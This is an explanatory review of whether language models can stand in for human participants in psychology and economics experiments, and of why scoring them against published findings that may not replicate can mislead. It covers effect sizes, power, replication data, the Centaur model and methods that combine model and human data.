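# Validating language models as simulated humans against findings that may not replicate

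## Simulated participants, experimental effects and replication

Large language models are programs that learn from a large body of writing to predict how a text will continue. Since the early 2020s, researchers in psychology, economics and political science have prompted these models to answer surveys and experiments as a person would. A model used this way is called a *simulated participant*, and a set of them is a *simulated sample*, which many researchers call a silicon sample. People are slow and expensive to recruit, while a model returns a thousand answers almost at once. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers' ambitions for the method vary. Some use simulated answers only to choose which hypotheses to test on people. Others substitute them for human data, including data on groups that are hard to recruit and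 on questionnaires too long for a person to finish.

Using language models in place of human participants requires evidence that they answer as people do. Researchers usually look for this evidence by running a published study on a model and checking whether it reproduces the published result. But that result may not be true of people. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 psychology findings on thousands of new participants, and only 15 replicated.

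### Running a simulated experiment

A problem about a discount shows the procedure. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator. The salesman mentions that another branch, 20 minutes away by car, sells the calculator for $5 less. One group read that the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125; the other group read the two prices the other way round. The total bill and the saving are the same in both versions, so anyone weighing only money against time should answer both alike. Yet 68% of the first group would make the trip, and only 29% of the second. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people set the saving against the price of the calculator, and $5 off $15 feels like more than $5 off $125. (Some later versions use larger sums, such as $20 off an item at $30 or $250.)

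To run this on a model, a researcher first decides whom the model should simulate. *Persona prompting* means giving the model a description of a person before the question. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, compare four designs: no description, an instruction to act as a human participant, that instruction plus an age, gender and education level, and a whole life story. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, explains that such a description can draw on statistical patterns in text that link ways of speaking to social roles. Those patterns come only from text up to the date when the training data end.

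The prompt then gives the stimulus, which is the text of one version of the problem, followed by the question, worded so that a program can read the answer. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, told the model to reply with a single capital letter and ended the prompt with a checklist repeating that instruction. They sent the discount problem to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a total of 1,040 times, 520 for each version. Each run was a new call that included nothing from the others.

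When the prompt is identical, the answers can differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. It gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z, and picks token i with probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model picks A 73% of the time at T = 1, 62% at T = 2, and almost always at T = 0.1. A simulated sample therefore varies for a different reason than a human one, in which the participants are different people.

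The researcher then discards unusable replies, calculates the share of "yes" answers in each condition, and applies the statistical test from the human study. Here there was no difference to test, because all 520 runs in each condition chose to travel. Reversing the order of the answer options changed almost nothing. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered a question of preference as if it had one right answer. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but this result shows how a simulated experiment can fail before any comparison with human results.

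### Effect size, significance and power

An *effect size* measures how much difference the manipulation makes, on a scale that allows comparison between studies. The odds ratio is a common measure for yes-or-no answers. In the 1981 data, the odds of travelling were 68 to 32 (about 2.1) for the cheap calculator and 29 to 71 (about 0.41) for the expensive one. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or roughly 5; Klein and colleagues put it at 4.96. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran the same problem on four models newer than GPT-3.5. At a temperature of 1.0, the odds ratios were 2.31 for Qwen 2 7B, 1.44 for Mistral 7B, 1.00 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for GPT-4o, so the effect appeared in the first two models but not in the other two.

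Effects on ratings are usually measured with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group). In one study that Klein and colleagues later repeated, people judged a manager's power from an organisation chart. The average rating was 5.01 when a long line joined the manager to the team below and 4.62 when the line was short. With a spread of about 0.7 points, d was 0.55. Because d divides by the spread, it can become very large when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. In *Many Labs 2*, people rated a costly scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, with a d of 0.78; GPT-3.5's answers produced a d of 9.25. Where two quantities vary together, researchers report the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1.

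A result is *statistically significant* when a difference at least that large would rarely arise by chance if there were no effect. Most of psychology sets "rarely" at 5%, written p < .05. Significance depends on sample size as well as on the effect. If 52% of one group say yes and 50% of another, the difference is far from significant with 100 people in each group (p ≈ .78) but clearly significant with 10,000 (p ≈ .005). With simulated samples, a researcher can generate as many answers as the budget allows and so make almost any difference significant, however small.

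*Power* is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If the true effect is d = 0.2, a study with 32 people per group will detect it about one time in eight, and a study with 400 per group about four times in five.

A *null result* is one that does not reach significance, and it may provide a lot of information about the size of an effect or very little. In one experiment, the name of an imaginary phone, P97 or P17, appeared to shift people's sales forecasts (d = 0.30). When Klein and colleagues repeated it with 6,826 people, they got d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.09. The interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and here it includes nothing larger than a trivial effect. In another of the original studies, the result for a group of Japanese students was d = 0.74, with an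 interval from −0.12 to 1.59. That was also a null result, but it was compatible with anything from no effect to an enormous one.

Those students took part in an experiment that also illustrates main effects and interactions. Participants read an essay for or against the death penalty, learned that the writer had no choice of side, and guessed the writer's real attitude on a scale from 1 to 15. American students rated the "for" writer at 10.82 and the "against" writer at 3.30, a gap of 7.5 points. Japanese students rated them at 9.27 and 7.02, a gap of 2.3. The *main effect* of the essay is the average of the two gaps, 4.9 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the gaps, 5.3 points, and measures how much the effect of the essay depends on the country. Interactions are harder to measure than main effects because, with the same total number of participants split evenly among the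 groups, the margin of error on the difference between the gaps is twice that on their average. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many participants.

### Why a published effect may be false or inflated

If psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, then at 80% power they find 80 of the true effects. The 5% significance threshold also lets through 45 of the 900 false ones, so about a third of the significant results are wrong. At 20% power they still get 45 false positives but find only 20 true effects, so more than two thirds of the significant results are wrong. Low power therefore makes significant results less reliable, as well as causing studies to miss true effects.

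Journals have long preferred significant results, so a reader who sees the 65 successes and few of the 935 failures cannot tell how many attempts were made. Flexible analysis adds to the false positives. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one is significant has a 23% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Choosing which participants to drop, or collecting data until p falls below .05, also raises the chance. Saynova and colleagues cite Ioannidis (2005) and Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) for the doubts about published findings. The second paper showed how undisclosed choices of this kind can make almost anything look significant.

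Published estimates tend to be too large even when the effect is real. With 32 people per group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.5 to be significant. If the true value is 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least about two and a half times the true value, and those are the estimates that get published. A replication's result isn't selected for significance, so it tends to fall back towards the truth, which is called *regression to the mean*. The study of the manager's chart had 64 participants and reported d = 0.55. Klein and colleagues had 7,890 participants and found 0.03. Some effects that did replicate also shrank, such as a contrast between two versions of the trolley dilemma, about sacrificing one life to save five, which went from 2.50 to 1.35. Not every effect shrank. One test of the false-consensus effect, people's habit of overestimating how many others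 share their choices, rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

### What a replication can settle

A *replication* is a new human study that tests the original claim. It usually counts as successful if the effect is significant and in the original direction. Researchers have run more than one replication of the discount problem, with different outcomes. Klein and colleagues replaced the calculator and jacket with a vase and a wall hanging, raised the prices to suit 2014, and asked 7,228 people. The effect was clear but less than half its original size.

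Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, kept the $5 saving and surveyed 505 Americans online. Only 11% said they would travel for the cheap calculator and 7% for the expensive one. Li and Feldman recorded the replication as unsuccessful.

| Sample | Would travel, cheap item | Would travel, dear item | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 181 students | 68% | 29% | 4.96 |
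| Klein and colleagues, 7,228 people | 49% | 32% | 2.06 |
| Li and Feldman, 505 people | 11% | 7% | about 1.8 |
| Park and colleagues, 1,040 runs of GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | none (no variation) |

Li and Feldman's counts give an odds ratio of about 1.8, with a 95% interval from just under 1 to about 3.3. That range includes both no effect and the 2.06 that Klein and colleagues found. After four decades of inflation, hardly anyone would drive 20 minutes to save $5, and when nine people in ten refuse under either wording, the wording can make little difference. A failed replication may therefore reflect changed circumstances, a different population, too small a sample or chance. It is strong evidence against an effect when the sample is large, the interval is narrow and the materials still work as intended.

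### Three ways to compare a model with people

The simplest comparison in Hullman and colleagues' survey of current practice checks whether a model reproduces the direction and significance of the original effects. The share of findings for which it reproduces both is its *agreement rate*. In the largest such study the survey cites, which covered 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, which suggests that some of the agreement came from a general tendency to produce significant effects.

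Liu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. For each test, they use the human data to estimate the probabilities of a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect, and do the same with the model's data. They then multiply each human probability by the matching model probability and add the products. If the human probabilities are 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04 and the model's are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, the score is 0.095 + 0.0005 + 0.034, or about 0.13. When the three human probabilities are equal, every model scores one third however it behaves, so a weak human study cannot be used to tell good simulators from bad ones.

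A second comparison uses both the correlation and the size of effects across many studies. The correlation can be perfect even when the sizes are wrong. If three human effects are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 and the model's are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the correlation is 1 but every effect is six times too large. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four experiments on how news stories frame an issue, with 400 simulated respondents per condition. With demographic personas, the Qwen model's effects correlated at 0.85 with the human ones, but they averaged 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for people. Liu and colleagues use a measure that penalises errors of scale as well as of pattern, with 1 for exact agreement. The three invented effects above would score about 0.06 on it, and the best result across ten models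 and four persona designs was 0.292.

The remaining approach compares whole distributions of responses. One measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the discount problem, 49% of people's answers and 100% of GPT-3.5's were to travel for the cheap item, so the distance is 0.51. Closely matching the distributions guarantees little about matching the effect, and vice versa. A model that chose to travel in 40% of runs in both conditions would come within nine points of the human figures in *Many Labs 2* but show no effect. Another with 90% and 73% would reproduce the 17-point effect but greatly overestimate how many people would travel.

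### Published findings as the answer key

All three comparisons usually score models against the published human result, which is sometimes wrong. A model that forecasts the same sales for the P97 and the P17 agrees with the 6,826 people in the replication, but scores lower against the original paper than a model whose forecasts change with the name. Errors in published effect sizes also distort the scores. Qwen's odds ratio of 2.31 on the discount problem is less than half the published 4.96 but close to the 2.06 from the far larger replication. A model may score highly against published results because it responds as people do or because it produces the effects psychologists have reported, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

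## The case that reproducing published findings validates a model

Researchers who test models against published findings know that any single finding can be wrong, so they rely on many. They argue that a model that matches people in many known studies has probably learned something general about human behaviour, so its answers deserve some trust in studies that nobody has run. Hullman and colleagues call this approach *validate-then-simulate*, a term they borrow from Kozlowski and Evans.

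### From simulated voters to simulated experiments

The first extensive test, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Language models are often criticized for repeating the prejudices in their training text. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model has many different biases, each close to the outlook of some group, and that the right prompt can select among them. They defined a model's *algorithmic fidelity* as the degree to which its answers reproduce the links between ideas, attitudes and social background that exist in real groups.

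Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer from an answer what sort of person the prompt described. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. The relationships among answers, backgrounds and behaviour should match those in human data. They set no numerical threshold, but asked for repeated support across many data sources, measures and groups.

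GPT-3 learned from more text by some kinds of people than by others, so its answers are a poor estimate of national opinion when the prompt doesn't describe a person's background. *Silicon sampling* corrects for this by taking backgrounds B from a representative human survey and prompting the model with each one. The estimated national vote is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B), where P(V | B) is the model's probability of a vote given a background and P(B) is the share of people in the survey with that background. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the model's probabilities for each group. If the model gives one group a 70% chance of voting Republican and another a 20% chance, and the groups make up 40% and 60% of the survey, the estimated Republican vote is 0.28 + 0.12, or 40%.

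In one study, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate people who had listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. They showed 7,675 human and simulated lists to 2,873 judges, who thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The judges guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, against 33% by chance. A second study simulated respondents to the American National Election Studies, a major survey of voters. GPT-3's average probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, while 40.4% of the human respondents reported voting for him. Across respondents, simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended. In a third study, GPT-3 was given a person's answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The strength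 of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human figures by 0.026 on average, though errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average.

The most direct objection is that the prompts included party and ideology, which nearly reveal how a strong partisan will vote. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, describe later work in which models' accuracy at predicting votes fell sharply once researchers removed those two cues. Argyle and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this objection. The correlation was at least 0.99 for strong partisans in all three elections, but for independents it was 0.31, 0.41 and then 0.02. Political scientists also find independents hard to predict, so the low figures are not entirely due to the model's limitations. Still, the overall correlation of 0.94 depends heavily on voters whose choices are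 easy to predict.

Economists applied the idea to decisions as well as opinions. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call the simulated participant *Homo silicus*, by analogy with *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. A researcher gives it money, information and preferences, puts it in a situation and sees what it chooses. Their reasons for expecting realistic choices are that the training text contains many examples of people shopping, bargaining and complaining about prices, and that it includes most published social science.

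A revised version of their paper, from February 2026, runs five experiments on newer models. In one, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of people in the original study called this unfair. GPT-4 always called it unfair when given a left-leaning persona, and was more tolerant when given a conservative or libertarian one. This political pattern persisted in ten rewritten versions designed to break it. In another experiment, 43 models chose which of two applicants to hire as a dishwasher. A minimum wage shifted their choices towards the more experienced applicant, as it had among real employers.

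The models did much worse in the *dictator game*, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total and Llama 3 70B the larger share for itself, and none came close to the human mix of choices. Horton and colleagues point out that the original paper was almost certainly in the training data, so training on a study does not ensure that a model will reproduce it. They then built a sample from personas that cared only about themselves, only about the total or only about fairness, in the proportions that best matched the human choices (53%, 37% and 10% for GPT-4o). In a different set of two-stage games, the mixed samples roughly halved the squared error, from 0.182 to 0.094. That is good evidence that a model can apply what it has learned from one game to a related one, although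 finding the proportions required human data.

Psychology experiments came next. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) proposes the *Turing Experiment*, in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants in a particular study, rather than one person as in Alan Turing's test. Aher and colleagues varied the participants' titles and surnames. They adjusted their prompts until the model reliably gave usable answers, and used no other criterion, so that they could not tune the wording towards the result they wanted.

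They ran four experiments. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The largest model tested almost always accepted offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or less, much as people do, while smaller models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer. The largest model also reproduced people's trouble with *garden path sentences*, which are grammatical but lead readers to misread them at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave every electric shock the experimenter ordered, compared with 26 of 40 people (65%) in the original study. With only 40 people, the original figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the two results are compatible but match only loosely.

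The fourth experiment tested the *wisdom of crowds*, the tendency of many people's guesses to average out close to the truth. The newer models failed this test. When asked for the melting point of aluminium, most simulated participants answered exactly 660 °C. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the typical answer to all five questions from the original study was exactly right, and the middle half of the answers did not vary at all. Aher and colleagues called this the *hyper-accuracy distortion* and suspected that training models to be truthful had caused it. The finding supports testing models against human results, because the comparison revealed a fault that would have been missed by checking only whether the answers looked plausible. It also weakens the argument from accumulation, because more capable models had done better in the first three experiments and nothing in those results suggested they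 would do worse in the fourth.

### Testing hundreds of published effects

When researchers test only four or five experiments, readers may suspect they chose ones that would work. Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, selected studies by explicit rules. From every article in the *Journal of Marketing* between January 2023 and May 2024, they kept the true experiments whose materials were available and which required no physical behaviour, such as eye movements. This left 45 studies from 14 papers, with 133 findings. For each study they created as many personas as there had been human participants, with matching characteristics, for a total of 19,447. Each persona was a separate run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which saw the original advertisements or packages, including pictures, and answered the original questions. The researchers then repeated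 the original statistical tests.

A significant finding counted as reproduced if the personas' result was also significant and in the same direction, and a null finding counted if their result was also null. The personas reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) and 6 of 22 interactions (27%), or 90 of 133 findings overall (68%). When they missed a significant main effect, their result was null rather than significant in the opposite direction. Their success rate was highest for findings with the strongest human evidence.

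| p value in the human study | Findings | Reproduced by personas |
|---|---|---|
| below .001 | 65 | 54 (83%) |
| .001 to .01 | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| .01 to .03 | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| .03 to .05 | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| .05 to .1 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| .1 to .5 | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| above .5 | 11 | 6 (55%) |

Yeykelis and colleagues interpret the top row as evidence that models capture robust phenomena, but the bottom two rows are less encouraging. Where people had shown a significant effect, the personas reproduced it 74% of the time (75 of 102). Where the human p value was above .1, the personas still produced a significant effect 58% of the time (14 of 24). The personas were therefore only modestly more likely to produce a significant effect when people had shown one. The sample of null findings is small, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Yeykelis and colleagues also warn that models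 risk "introducing spurious findings".

The same problem appears in the 156 experiments mentioned earlier, which Cui, Li and Zhou chose at random from psychology and management. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports that the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, often with larger effects than people had shown. If the same model reproduced 81% of the main effects and turned 83% of the null results significant, a significant simulated effect would be almost no evidence that the human study had found one. The two figures may come from different models, so a significant simulated effect could be more informative than this.

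Large tests answer the objection that the examples were hand-picked, and they show that agreement between models and published findings extends well beyond famous studies. But an average success rate does not show whether a model will reproduce the next study. Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui, Li and Zhou's data the rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% when studies touched on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, so the overall rate depends on which topics are in the sample. The rate would also be misleading if models did well because the studies were in their training data, a possibility that researchers have since examined with reworded moral scenarios. Yeykelis and colleagues checked for this by asking Claude about the papers and testing whether it could pick out original sentences from five of them. It mostly could not, but a model may have learned a result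 even if it does not recognise a sentence from the paper.

Agreement on direction and significance can also hide very different behaviour. Hoq and Weninger compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a credibility label from an AI system. The label had a small effect on people, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation in their ratings. All three models showed a significant effect, so each would count as a success. But the label accounted for about 0.2% of the variation for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 9B, and 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, more than fifty times the human figure. People also rated headlines that suited their politics 0.50 points higher than headlines that did not. GPT-5.2 came close, with a gap of 0.43 points, while Llama showed no gap. GPT-5.2, the newer and larger model, simulated people much better than Llama here,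 but the agreement rate for the label effect would not have shown the difference.

### Centaur and the claim to cover any experiment

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they present Centaur, a model that can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural ...". They built it by *fine-tuning* Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of data. Their data set, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all transcribed into text. The model learned only from the words that recorded a participant's response, so it learned to predict what people chose rather than to complete the instructions.

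Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by how much probability it gave to each choice a person actually made. The score is the average *negative log-likelihood*, −log p, so lower is better. On the 10% of participants held back from training, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Centaur therefore typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychological models.

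The team then tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. Psych-101 includes a task in which spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in a version with magic carpets (0.51 against 0.63). It also did better in a game with three options, when the closest games in training had two (0.42 against 0.62). In logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately left out of Psych-101, Centaur scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92, but this raised the probability given to the actual answer only from about 15% to 19%. Centaur also did well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

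These tests have an advantage over agreement rates because they compare the model's predictions with what each participant chose, whether or not the study reached a significant result. A false published conclusion therefore distorts the score less. But in all of these tests, Centaur saw a real person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one, and a simulated participant has no real person's choices to build on. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a game in which one of two options pays more often, until the odds reverse halfway through without warning. A crude model that repeats the last choice will predict most of a person's moves correctly, because people usually stay with the same option. If the model plays the game on its own, however, it will keep choosing the same option even after the odds reverse.

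Centaur had a similar weakness when Namazova and colleagues let it play alone. It predicted choices in the reversal game better than Llama did, but it adapted less when the odds changed, and in some runs it never switched. The benchmark for that game was data from a mathematical learning model, so the comparison with people was indirect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning, Centaur made far more errors than the human participants.

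Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of this kind, with better results. In the *horizon task*, people choose between two options and explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how often the model chose the better option as the number of remaining choices changed. By that measure, Centaur did not show the effect the task was designed to test. It can therefore score about as well as people without reproducing the pattern that interests psychologists, so the claim that it can simulate any experiment goes beyond the evidence.

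Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) raise a separate objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They found that other models came close to Centaur's fit on the treasure-hunting task without any training on it, once they had a description of its structure. They conclude that matching human choices is no evidence that a model reaches them in a human way. This counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but much less against its use as a simulated participant. Namazova and colleagues observe that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, as long as it behaves realistically.

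### The comparison with human replications

Defenders of published findings as a standard argue that a 76% agreement rate should not be troubling, because human replications often do worse. Yeykelis and colleagues cite a well-known project in which 39% of psychology studies replicated, and a set of ten sensory marketing studies of which two replicated. They conclude that personas match the success of human replications and may exceed it.

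However, the two percentages measure different things. A human replication tests whether an effect exists in people, while a simulation tests whether a model agrees with a paper. If an effect is false, people usually won't show it, and neither should an accurate simulation of them. It would be a warning sign if a model reproduced more of the same findings than people did. Nobody had rerun these 133 marketing findings on people, and they may well be more reliable than the psychology studies, since nearly half had p values below .001. But if fewer than 76% of them are true, the model must have reproduced some false ones.

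Interactions are harder to replicate than main effects, both with models and with people. Yeykelis and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of published interactions in organisational research would replicate, and a review in which 8 of 41 interactions (20%) did, compared with 48 of 90 other effects (53%). Their personas reproduced 27% of interactions, which is between those two rates for interactions. On this view, the personas fail where the human literature is weakest, so a failed simulation might help identify doubtful findings.

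With only 22 interactions, though, the true rate for the personas could be anywhere from about 11% to 50%. Similar rates can also have different causes. Human studies often have too few participants to measure an interaction, whereas a model may be wrong about how groups differ. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, people's politics slightly changed how they responded to the credibility label. GPT-5.2 showed almost none of this interaction, while Gemma's was about four times the human size and Llama's more than five times. The parallel would be persuasive if models missed the same interactions that human replications miss, but checking this requires human replications of those findings.

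Yeykelis and colleagues go further and suggest that when people and personas disagree, the personas might sometimes be the better guide. Human samples have their own biases, and personas can represent groups that are hard to recruit. But they acknowledge that models learn from text containing the same biases. A more varied set of personas helps only if the model correctly predicts how the missing groups behave, and evidence that it does has to come from those groups.

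### Models as pilots

The least contested argument is that simulated studies are cheap. Yeykelis and colleagues ran their 45 studies for tens of dollars in a few hours, once they had designed the prompts, and Argyle and colleagues' word-list study cost $29. At those prices, a researcher can try dozens of wordings before paying any participants. Yeykelis and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people preferred a camera developed with a university. The effect held when they told the model that participants had been recruited in a shopping mall, but disappeared for personas aged 18 to 22, over 65 or from the rural Deep South. Without human data on these variations, the results are hypotheses about when the effect holds.

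Errors matter less in a pilot, because a human study follows, but they can still cause problems. Suppose a simulation gives an effect of d = 0.5 when the true value is 0.2. A researcher who wants 80% power will recruit about 64 people per group instead of the almost 400 needed, and the human study will detect the effect only about one time in five. A pilot can also lead researchers to drop a good idea because the model missed the effect, and then no human study will correct the mistake.

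Several researchers whose results most strongly support simulation recommend using it alongside human studies. Horton and colleagues write that their results "will still require empirical confirmation", and compare a simulation to an economist's toy model, which helps people think and choose what to test. Aher and colleagues suggest that simulations could inform the design of costly experiments. Peng and Yang want models to extend classical methods without replacing them, and Hoq and Weninger write that model data "are not interchangeable with human samples". Yeykelis and colleagues would use failed simulations to decide which findings people should replicate first, although they also hope that successful ones will increase confidence in existing results.

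Argyle and colleagues are more permissive, saying that researchers can use models "prior to or in the absence of human data", but only after establishing algorithmic fidelity for the topic in question. Establishing it requires answers from people on that topic, and researchers have to judge how far the topic extends. GPT-3's success with partisan voters did not carry over even to independents in the same election.

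## The case for requiring human data in every study

Hullman and colleagues argue that even extensive past agreement between a model and people does not justify replacing people with the model in a new study. The model may match people in a hundred experiments and fail to match them in the next, and a researcher who has no human answers from that experiment cannot tell whether it failed. They therefore want every firm conclusion about people to rest on human data, and they recommend statistical methods that use a model's answers to supplement those data.

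### Three ways to combine models and people

In *validate-then-simulate*, researchers use human data only at the start, to check the model. Hullman and colleagues call the supporting evidence *heuristic* because it has no stated error rate. As an example, they cite researchers who found that models reproduce the main effects in trust games and concluded that models can be used to study human trust more broadly.

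In *simulate-then-validate*, the researcher runs many candidate studies on a model, picks the most promising and repeats those with people. The simulation influences which studies are run with people, but the conclusions are based on human answers.

*Statistical calibration* combines human and model data in the same study. A sample of people answers the questions, and the model predicts their answers and those of many other people. The researcher measures the model's errors on the sample and uses them to correct the overall estimate.

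The acceptable strategy depends on the study's purpose. Exploratory research looks for hypotheses worth testing, and Hullman and colleagues accept simulation alone for much of it. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis and reports an estimate with a known margin of error. Researchers doing confirmatory work already have to justify their assumptions, for example by assigning participants to conditions at random, and Hullman and colleagues see no reason to exempt simulations.

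### When a model could stand in for people

The theoretical part of the argument comes from economics. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) work out when a researcher can replace a human measurement with a model's output and still get a valid estimate. Hullman and colleagues apply two of their conditions to simulated participants.

The first condition is *no leakage*, meaning that the test scenarios were not in the model's training data. A researcher who tests a model on 50 scenarios wants to know how it would do on all similar scenarios a study might use. If some of the 50 were in the training data, the model may do better on them than on the others, and the test will overstate its accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by training their own model, using one with public training data, or studying only material written after the model's training cutoff. Each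 option has a drawback, since the models that best match people are usually large commercial ones with undisclosed training data.

A researcher can also avoid the condition by defining the full set of scenarios in advance, such as every combination of group size and stake in a game, and testing the model on a random sample of them. The result is a fair estimate for the whole set even if the model has memorised part of it, but it applies only to that set.

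The second condition is that the model's errors must not change the estimated quantity. For an average, the errors must cancel out. For a difference between two groups, the average error must be the same in both. For a regression slope, the errors must be uncorrelated with the explanatory variable. Ludwig and colleagues show that a model can be within a small margin of the truth on every input and still make errors in a pattern that biases the estimate.

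Checking the second condition requires human answers to the new study's own questions. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be sure the condition held would no longer need the simulation.

### How accurate predictions can give a wrong effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether supporters of party B give more to a charity than supporters of party A. In reality, A's supporters give $10.00 on average and B's give $10.50. The model predicts averages of $9.75 and $10.75, which are 25 cents too low for A and 25 cents too high for B. If the groups are the same size, the average error is zero, and neither group's average is off by more than 2.5%. But the model's estimate of the difference between the groups is $1.00, twice the true difference of 50 cents.

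Let Z be 0 for party A and 1 for party B, and let ε be the model's prediction minus the person's answer. Regressing predictions instead of answers on Z changes the slope from β to β + Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z). Here the covariance is 0.125 and the variance is 0.25, so the slope rises by 0.50. The same formula applies if Z marks the experimental condition instead of the party.

Predictions of yes-or-no answers can go wrong in the same way. If 50% of one group and 40% of another say yes, the true gap is 10 points. A model that predicts 90% of individuals' answers correctly in each group could make all its mistakes towards "yes" in the first group and towards "no" in the second. Its estimates would then be 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 points.

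Less extreme cases also cause trouble. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) examined studies that label documents, for example by whether a post contains hate speech, and then regress the labels on characteristics of the people who posted. In the paper's simulated data, the labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues put the bias at roughly 30%.

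A bias of about 2.2 times the standard error would produce coverage of about 40%. Quadrupling the number of documents would halve the standard error but not change the bias, so coverage would fall below 1%. Generating more simulated answers therefore makes a biased estimate look more certain without bringing it closer to the truth.

Some errors in a model's predictions don't affect the estimated effect. Hullman and colleagues describe an analysis by Perkowski in which a model predicts each person's answer in both conditions of an experiment. If the model overestimates someone's answers by the same amount in each condition, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The estimated effect is wrong only if the errors differ on average between conditions. A model can therefore predict people's answers poorly but estimate the effect correctly, or the reverse.

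*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in a Swedish trial of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. Among the participants set aside for testing, a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The team fine-tuned four open models on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. The models then predicted that the payment would change vaccination by 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. When the team instead fine-tuned the original models on a pilot sample from the Swedish trial, most of the predicted vaccination rates fell within sampling error of the real ones, but the predicted effects of the payment were only 1.6 to 2.8 points. These predictions followed the pilot, where the raw difference was 1.6 points.

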